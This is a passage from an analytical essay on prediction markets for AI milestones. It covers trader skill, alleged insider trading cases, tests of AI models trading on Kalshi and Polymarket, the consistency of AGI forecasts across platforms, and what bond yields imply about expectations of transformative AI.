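Two kinds of launch would help separate the effect of attention from the effect of information. Some launches disappoint reviewers, and Barber and Odean's argument implies that these should still attract buyers. Others coincide with a large unrelated news story and get less coverage than a similar model usually would. If prices jump less and reverse less on those days, coverage is probably responsible for the larger moves after other launches.

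Some new accounts, however, belong to well-informed traders. American soldier Gannon Ken Van Dyke allegedly opened a Polymarket account on December 26, 2025, a week before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he made more than $400,000 by using classified information about the operation, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). A study of AI markets that treated every newcomer as part of an excited crowd would misclassify traders with inside information, and the profits of a few such traders could hide the crowd's losses.

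### Who makes the money?

Akey and colleagues (2026) found that profits on Polymarket are concentrated in a small share of accounts, and Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) identified a small group of traders who appear to be skilled. Skill is much harder to establish than concentration, because luck alone can concentrate profits. If 1,000 people with no special knowledge each spend $10 on correctly priced one-cent contracts, about ten will win and take all the profits.

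A good record is weak evidence of skill when many people trade, because some will do well by luck. Suppose 10,000 traders without any skill each make 20 even-money bets. About 59 of them will win at least 16. In their next 20 bets, those 59 should average only ten wins, while skilled traders should average more. It therefore makes sense to study accounts that do well in one period and again in the next.

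A small skilled group can still set the price, because a group's influence depends on its total money rather than its number of traders. If traders have logarithmic utility, 50 skilled traders with $2,000 each have as much influence as 1,000 casual traders with $100 each. The balance between skilled and casual money matters most just after a launch, when casual money arrives quickly and skilled traders may have their money tied up in other contracts.

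Whether such people trade AI contracts is unknown. Someone who has learned to price basketball games has no obvious advantage in guessing when Anthropic will release a model. The sums are also small. A trader who earned 1% of the volume on October's leaderboard contracts would have made about $43,000, enough to justify some effort, but 1% of the volume on one Arena-score threshold would be $58. Any skilled traders are most likely to be in the popular month-end contracts, where prices near the deadline have also looked most sensible. A researcher could settle the matter with Polymarket's records by identifying accounts with persistent profits in other subjects, then checking how often they trade AI contracts and whether they keep winning there.

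Some people do have an obvious advantage in AI contracts, because they work for the companies concerned.

### The Google engineer

On May 27, 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, where he traded as AlphaRaccoon. The CFTC sued him the same day.

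The contracts were about Google's annual list of its most searched people, "Year in Search", and not about AI milestones. Law360 reports that the Google engineer allegedly traded more than 20 of them, including one on whether Pope Leo XIV would come first, and got almost every one right. According to TecnoAndroid's *Polymarket, la difesa dell’ingegnere Google*, he staked about €2.4 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025.

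The case matters to AI contracts because the alleged access was ordinary. Google told CBS News that he had found the material with a tool open to all employees (*Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). Many people at an AI laboratory, including those who write the announcement, can learn a model's name or release date early. Staff at Arena, and at companies testing unreleased models there, may know a score before the public does.

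Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges on September 2. TecnoAndroid says the lawyers don't deny he used internal data. They argue that his contracts were bets rather than swaps (the kind of financial contract the federal law covers), and that American law doesn't apply to a foreigner trading from Zurich. He allegedly used Polymarket's international exchange, which the CFTC doesn't supervise.

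On October 26 a judge in the same federal district rejected a similar motion from Van Dyke. She held that the commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information but left the question of whether his contracts were swaps for trial. The ruling weakens Spagnuolo's position but doesn't settle it, because two of the five counts against Van Dyke rest on rules about government secrets, which don't cover Google's search data, and only Spagnuolo makes the Zurich argument. The court doesn't seem to have ruled on Spagnuolo's motion yet.

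The Information reported in December 2025 that AI companies were rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Google called Spagnuolo's alleged bets a serious breach of its policies and put him on leave. But many firms wrote their trading rules for shares, and the law firm Debevoise advises them in *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) to check that the rules also cover event contracts.

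An effective ban on insider betting has to cover all AI contracts, because a rule against betting on one's own employer would leave a large gap. An OpenAI engineer who knows that the company will soon release a strong model can profit by buying No on Google in the month-end contract, without trading any contract that names OpenAI.

### Do insiders make prices better?

The argument for tolerating insiders is that they know the answer, so their trades can make prices more accurate. According to Fortune (2026), Spagnuolo bet against a candidate to whom the market gave, on average, about an 85% chance of being the most searched person, and bet on the singer d4vd, whose price was near zero. D4vd came first. An 85% forecast of something that doesn't happen adds 0.72 to the Brier score, so any trade that lowered that price improved the forecast.

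It's less clear that he moved the price far. Insiders make more money when their buying doesn't move the price, so they have a reason to trade slowly and say nothing. The reported prices were still badly wrong while he was allegedly betting against them. Google was also going to publish the list within weeks, so even if the prices had fully corrected, the public would have learned what was on it only slightly sooner.

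The case against insiders is that somebody has to lose to them. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows how this raises the cost of trading for everyone. Take a maker who believes that a contract has a chance p of paying out. A fraction α of the traders who accept her offers are insiders who know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. She can't tell them apart, but a purchase makes Yes more likely, since an insider buys only when the event will happen. To break even, she has to charge buyers

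p(1 + α)/(p(1 + α) + (1 − p)(1 − α)).

| Insiders' share of trades | Buyer's price, 50% chance | Buyer's price, 10% chance | Ordinary buyer's average loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51 cents | 10.4 cents | 4% |
| 10% | 55 cents | 12.0 cents | 16% |
| 30% | 65 cents | 17.1 cents | 42% |

These losses fall hardest on people buying unlikely outcomes, and may be part of why longshots do badly. If the losses drive ordinary traders away, insiders make up a larger share of those who remain, and the market maker has to charge even more. Eventually hardly anyone trades, and insiders can't make the price more accurate because they have nobody to trade with.

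Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone already knows the answer. A few days before a release, dozens of people know the date, and a price that reflects their knowledge is a better forecast. Nobody at any laboratory knows which company will lead in a year, so insiders trading that contract have at most a small advantage, but fear of them could still keep market makers away. Contracts that pay out on an announcement have a worse problem, because the people who know the answer may also be able to change it. For example, an executive who has bet on "AGI announced before 2030" could help write the announcement.

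### AI systems that trade

According to the attention argument, obscure contracts lack traders willing to check them and bet against the crowd. AI traders could in principle fill that gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast by the company FutureSearch that took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. At that cost, a forecast would be worth paying for to earn the $20 available from correcting the deeper automated market described earlier, but not the $2 expected from correcting the shallow one.

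In the best-documented results so far, all six models tested lost money. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave each model $10,000 to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, and could put at most 15% of an account into one market.

| Model | Trades | Return | Settled positions that won |
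|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% |

These losses are very weak evidence about AI contracts. Only one of the 29 series on offer was about how AI models rank, and weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. The models also often bet on the same temperatures, so the six accounts amount to fewer than six independent tests.

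Some of the loss came from trading costs. The models could only accept existing offers, and the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. They sold most of their positions before settlement and paid that gap each time. But Grok 4.1 Fast traded least and lost most, about $24 per trade, so its forecasts must have been bad as well. The models that did more research didn't do better.

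On Polymarket, the same models lost an average of only 1.1% in a month, compared with the 22.6% the paper reports for Kalshi over the same weeks. One model never traded on Polymarket and another made just 18 trades there, so caution may explain much of the difference. The 22.6% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures, which show the Kalshi accounts shrinking by about 12% on average between February 14 and March 9. For the 22.6% to be right, the accounts must have been almost intact on February 9, but at least two were well down by then.

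Grok 4.20's account shows how misleading a short record can be. On February 6 it was up 15.5% after 17 days of correct predictions, and someone who had stopped the experiment then could have reported a profitable AI trader. Five days later it lost 9% in a single session when several related bets failed together, and it finished down 20%.

### Claims of profit

Astral Codex Ten describes a founder at a 2026 forecasting conference who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If the story is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation. Someone betting at fair prices has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, however they bet, because their expected wealth can't grow. But successful gamblers are more likely than failed ones to seek out bloggers. If all 2.48 million accounts in the Polymarket data had each gambled $35 at fair prices to try to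 reach $2 million, as many as 43 could be expected to succeed.

The evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. The founder told the story himself, and nobody has published the account's trades or deposits. FutureSearch's claim to have beaten the stock market by 25% is also self-reported, and a margin of that size is much easier to reach by luck. Doubts about advertised winnings extend beyond AI. In June 2026, Fortune warned in a headline on its *Polymarket* page that winning bets shown on social media might not be real.

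Public tournaments are better evidence, although forecasters stake no money in them. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and a system from Preseen, the company behind the $2 million story, came third. Partway through the summer cup, that system had fallen to 40th, while two humans and two machines from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. The best systems seem close to the best human forecasters, but fifty questions are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

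That makes the profits plausible but doesn't confirm them. A machine no better than a good human can still make money by examining hundreds of markets a week, and the founder's account suggests that his system did this. He said he couldn't repeat it because his system had already taken the easy profits and others were competing for the rest. None of these reports gives the share of the profit, if any, that came from AI contracts.

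Laboratories have released stronger models since the Prediction Arena trial, so the losses in it don't show the limit of what machines can do. The trial still has the best records, and it included accounts that failed. Repeating it with current models that can post offers as well as accept them would be more informative than another founder's story.

### When news makes a forecast worse

If machines come to set prices in AI markets, it matters whether they overreact to headlines, as people are said to. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, dating from the first seven months of 2025. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with up to ten news excerpts published before the question opened. The table shows the share of correct yes-or-no answers.

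| Model | Technology, no news | Technology, with news | All questions, no news | All questions, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 52% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 48% | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 64% | 66% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 68% | 63% | 66% |

News made three of the four models worse on technology questions, the category closest to AI milestones. Each category had only 25 questions, so the three models' scores fell by four, four and two answers. News helped all four models on finance. With news, GPT-5, the newest of the four, improved overall and didn't get worse in any category, which is weak evidence that the problem may fade as models improve.

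Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and blame three kinds of error. The first is recency bias. One model predicted from memory that the S&P 500 would not close above 6,050 on June 13, then switched to yes after reading about record highs. The second is giving rumors too much weight. One model correctly rated it unlikely that tariffs on China would pass 150% by the end of June, then reversed its forecast after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely. The third is misreading the question. News led one model to confuse MATS, an academic program, with the Mid-America Trucking Show.

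The examples are believable, but they don't measure a bias, because the paper doesn't count how often each habit occurred or how often news corrected an error. In the S&P case, the forecast rose from 34% to 54%, and a 54% forecast that fails isn't strong evidence of bias. The paper's Brier scores are also suspect. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but scored 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, its score could have been no higher than 0.34. Some models may have reported their confidence in "no" where the formula expected the probability of "yes".

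Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with 2026 models. A better version for AI contracts would give a model the news one day at a time before and after a launch, record its forecast each day, and apply the movement test that Augenblick and Rabin use on prices. It could also give the model the same facts in two forms, a technical report and a press article, to see whether excited wording changes the forecast.

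The test should include several systems, because their errors may not be independent. FutureSearch and Preseen put the probability that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, but their agreement is reassuring only if they reached those numbers separately. Many trading systems use models from the same few laboratories and search the same web. If a thousand of them read the same enthusiastic launch coverage and make the same mistake, they will move the price much as a crowd of excited newcomers would, but faster and with more money.

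## Do markets agree about the same milestone?

Comparing prices for the same milestone on different exchanges can reveal an error before the outcome is known, which is useful for AGI contracts that won't resolve for years. If a milestone trades at 20% on one exchange and 30% on another, at least one price is off by five points or more, whatever the true chance is. The comparison works only if both contracts pay on the same event, by the same deadline and under the same rules. It doesn't show which price is wrong, and when prices match, forecasters may still all be making the same mistake.

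Contracts that look alike often don't cover the same milestone. Polymarket's month-end leaderboard contract pays out based on which company leads, while Kalshi's pays out based on which model leads. Someone who bets against Google on Polymarket and hedges by buying contracts on every model Kalshi lists will lose on both markets if Google wins with an unlisted model.

### What the AGI numbers measure

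In December 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026, while traders on Manifold thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The table adds later prices, including Kalshi prices reported by Solflare, and forecasts from people who don't trade.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi and Polymarket, December 2025 | OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | 11% to 15% |
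| Kalshi, April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 15% |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 12% |
| Kalshi, April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 44% |
| Kalshi, 2026 | Any company announces AGI before 2030 | 71% |
| Manifold, December 2025 | AGI arrives | Even odds before or after 2036 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotic one | Median of 2032 |
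| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The prices for an announcement by the end of 2026 hardly moved, even though less time remained for one. If the chance was 13% for the whole year and the same each month, the contract should have been worth about 8 cents by early June. It was at 12 cents, so either traders had come to think an announcement was more likely, or the price included something else, such as the risk that a dispute would be decided wrongly.

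Comparing questions put to the same crowd shows roughly how much the wording matters. On Kalshi, replacing "OpenAI" with "any company" raises the price for an announcement before 2030 from 44 to 71 cents. On Metaculus, the July median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, about four years before the median for the first general AI system. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* sets out the harder tests for the later milestone. A system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to identify it as an AI, assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

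The 18-year gap between the Metaculus and expert medians can't be divided neatly into differences of wording and differences of opinion. The institute's definition covers every kind of desk job but requires no robot, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. The expert median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The panel's median chance of arrival before 2100 was 80%, so the experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

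Different wording probably explains only part of the gap. Metaculus also asks whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, and *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) notes that the forecast has stayed above 95% since the autumn of 2023. The experts' 40% by 2050 is so much lower that the two groups very likely hold different views about AI, although only putting the same question to both would prove it.

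The two exchanges' markets on OpenAI's announcement are the closest match in the table, and their December prices were at most four points apart. Even a gap of that size can last. Suppose Yes costs 11 cents on Kalshi and 15 on Polymarket. A trader can buy Yes on Kalshi for 11 cents and No on Polymarket for 85, then collect $1 in a year whether the outcome is Yes or No. Her return before fees is 4.2%, less than the 5% she might earn elsewhere, and she runs the risk that the two exchanges could decide the outcome differently.

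### Medians that don't subtract

Forecasts seem to contradict each other even within Metaculus. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* cites earlier medians of April 14, 2026 for weakly general AI and January 26, 2031 for the first general AI system, a gap of 57 months. On a separate question about the length of that gap, the median forecast was 25.8 months.

The post's author confirmed that the direct question used the same criteria for the later milestone, but couldn't tell which criteria it used for the earlier one. Even if all the definitions matched, the numbers could be consistent, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Take a forecaster who considers three futures equally likely:

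| Future | Weakly general AI arrives in | General AI arrives in | Wait between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 7 years | 6 years |
| B | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| C | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Median | 2 years | 7 years | 2 years |

The forecaster's medians for the two dates are 60 months apart, but her median wait between them is 24 months. These forecasts are consistent. She thinks that if a system passes the easier tests very soon, it will do so through some narrow strength and still be far from general. The difference between the average dates, however, must equal the average wait. Here the average dates are 3⅔ and 7 years away, and the average wait is 3⅓ years. Comparing averages would therefore be a better test of Metaculus's consistency, though a few forecasts of very late dates could dominate the averages.

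Readers of the post suggested other causes, including forecasts that nobody had updated and different people answering each question. The second seems likely, since in June 2026 Andrews and Farboodi counted 344 participants on the question about the wait and more than 1,900 on the one about the date of the first general system. On an exchange, someone could profit by trading such questions against each other until their prices agreed. Metaculus has no such trading, so an inconsistency there can last until forecasters notice it.

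### Prices that have to fit together

Traders can profit from inconsistent prices between contracts without knowing anything about AI. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) searched Polymarket for such opportunities, known as arbitrage, and for the traders who took them. Their summary, *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, puts the total profit at about $40 million between April 2024 and April 2025.

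The simplest arbitrage involves one question. If Yes costs 45 cents and No costs 52, buying both costs 97 cents and pays $1. Arbitrage can also arise when exactly one of several options must win. Suppose the Yes prices of ten companies in a leaderboard market add up to $1.06. Buying No on all ten then costs $8.94, and nine of those contracts pay $1 each, for a certain profit of 6 cents. The return is only 0.7%, which shows why a small excess over $1 can persist.

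A third kind links separate markets. Suppose a contract on a model's release by April 23 costs 60 cents, but one on its release by April 30 costs 55. The prices can't both be right, because a model released by the 23rd is also out by the 30th. A trader can buy No on the earlier deadline for 40 cents and Yes on the later one for 55. She pays 95 cents in total and collects $1, or $2 if the model is released from the 24th through the 30th.

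AI contracts offer many such links. An announcement by OpenAI is also an announcement by some company, so the OpenAI contract has to be priced below the any-company contract, and it is, at 44 cents against 71 cents. Other links are less certain than they look. A system could pass every test in Metaculus's definition of general AI and still fail its definition of weakly general AI, which sounds easier, because it had seen too many SAT exams in training.

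The $40 million covers every subject on the site in a year that included an American presidential election, so it is little evidence of how often AI prices conflict. It also counts inconsistencies that traders exploited, and exploiting them tends to remove them. Consistent prices can still be badly wrong. Kalshi's April prices for an OpenAI announcement rise with each later deadline, as consistency requires, but they would still rise if every price were double what it should be.

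### What a dollar is worth after AGI

A trader and a forecaster with the same belief about AGI can give different numbers, because the trader is paid in money, which may be worth less in a world with AGI. Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI at 30% and expects to be twice as rich if it arrives. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her if AGI arrives as it is if AGI doesn't.

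At a price of π, a Yes contract gains her 1 − π if AGI arrives and costs her π if it doesn't. If q is her belief and m is the relative value of a dollar in a world with AGI, she is indifferent when

q · m · (1 − π) = (1 − q) · π,

which gives

π = qm/(qm + 1 − q).

With q at 0.3 and m at 0.5, the price is 0.15/0.85, or about 18 cents. If all traders were like her, the contract would trade at 18 cents while a Metaculus forecast stood at 30%, without anyone being wrong. The table shows how the result changes with m, and what belief a price of 44 cents would imply.

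| Value of a dollar with AGI, compared with a dollar without it | Price that a 30% belief supports | Belief that a 44-cent price implies |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 30 cents | 44% |
| Half | 18 cents | 61% |
| A tenth | 4 cents | 89% |
| Double | 46 cents | 28% |

The last row describes someone who expects AGI to take her job. A dollar would be worth more to her if that happened, so she would pay more than 30 cents for the contract as insurance. The direction of the adjustment depends on who is trading. If AGI killed everyone, a winning contract would be worth nothing, so its price can't reflect that danger.

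This probably matters little for Kalshi's contracts, because OpenAI could announce AGI without anyone's wealth doubling or anyone losing a job, but it would matter a lot for a contract that paid only if AI transformed the economy.

### Interest rates as a forecast

No such contract attracts much money, but bonds are a close substitute because their prices depend on how much investors value money in the future. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates can serve as a forecast of transformative AI, defined as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be far richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so either belief reduces lending and raises real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would destroy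 their value while fast growth might raise it.

The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly they want to even out their spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues also calculated interest rates for different beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, because investors are uncertain about the timing. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise brings 30% growth.

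| Investors' belief in transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Increasing the assumed chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because people have less reason to save whether or not AI causes extinction. At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and no real rate in their data had ever passed 5%. They concluded that either investors gave very little weight to transformative AI within ten years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates.

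By March 31, 2026, the 30-year rate had reached 2.75%, its highest in at least 20 years, Halperin said in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The rise of 1.15 points is about what the model predicts if investors went from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance by 2043. Halperin, however, attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation, and thinks borrowing for data centers is probably adding to it. He claims only that investors don't expect anything like 30% growth soon. Growth of 5% would be astounding by historical standards, but he says it would be hard to detect in interest rates.

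Bond investors and Kalshi's traders could both be right, because OpenAI can announce AGI before 2030 without the economy growing at 30%. The bond evidence conflicts with the much stronger claim that AI will transform the whole economy within a decade.

It conflicts with that belief only if fast growth raises interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. In some models, it consists partly of new products, so even rich people still value an extra dollar and keep saving. Who gets the money matters too. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca modeled an economy in which households' shares of the future AI workforce depend on their wealth when the AI is invented, and found that expecting this raises interest rates well before the invention. A year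 later, Maresca published a model with the opposite result. In its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, and people who buy safe bonds may end up poorer, so they want to save more.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that interest rates reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so a newly rich minority's reluctance to save would dominate, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting most people. But the two sides disagree about the direction of the effect as well as its size, and theory alone doesn't resolve the dispute.

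### What bonds did when models came out

Andrews and Farboodi measured which way US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields for up to 30 trading days before and after each date. Many of these periods overlap, so they used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the releases near it. To see how often chance would produce similar results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates drawn within each year.

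Yields fell, with an average decline of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Inflation-linked bonds showed the same pattern. (Bond prices rise when yields fall, but MIT Sloan's article on an earlier version of the study reports that prices fell.) With 15 trading days on each side of the release, and a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce a result this large about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

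The researchers then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier and showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved later. So good news about AI progress went with lower interest rates, the reverse of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. If that relationship is real, low rates aren't evidence that investors doubt transformative AI.

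It is hard to say what investors were thinking. In a simple model where everyone shares the gains, the decline implies each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich economy's normal growth and a strange response to three years of rapid AI progress. Maresca's explanation avoids this problem. So does a theory that AI will raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, but the cost of insuring against an American default barely changed around the releases.

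The sorting method may explain why yields didn't rise after apparently bad news. A median date should drift later during six weeks in which nothing happens, so a mildly encouraging release could still be counted among the 13 bad ones. Another Metaculus forecast supports this. Its probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 around the other 17. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast got too close to 100% to rise much further.

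With 30 dates, other news is a constant problem. For instance, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Removing any one release left the results for the 17 similar, but removing certain sets of two or three made the results statistically insignificant.

The most damaging objection concerns which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, used a wider sample of 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The rise is less certain than the fall, since some of his tests couldn't distinguish it from the general trend in yields. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, the distinction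 Andrews and Farboodi rely on.

Open and closed models use much the same technology. If bond investors respond to them in opposite ways, they may be judging who will profit from AI more than how soon it will arrive. In that case, their trades can't show whether 2032 or 2050 is the better forecast for AGI.
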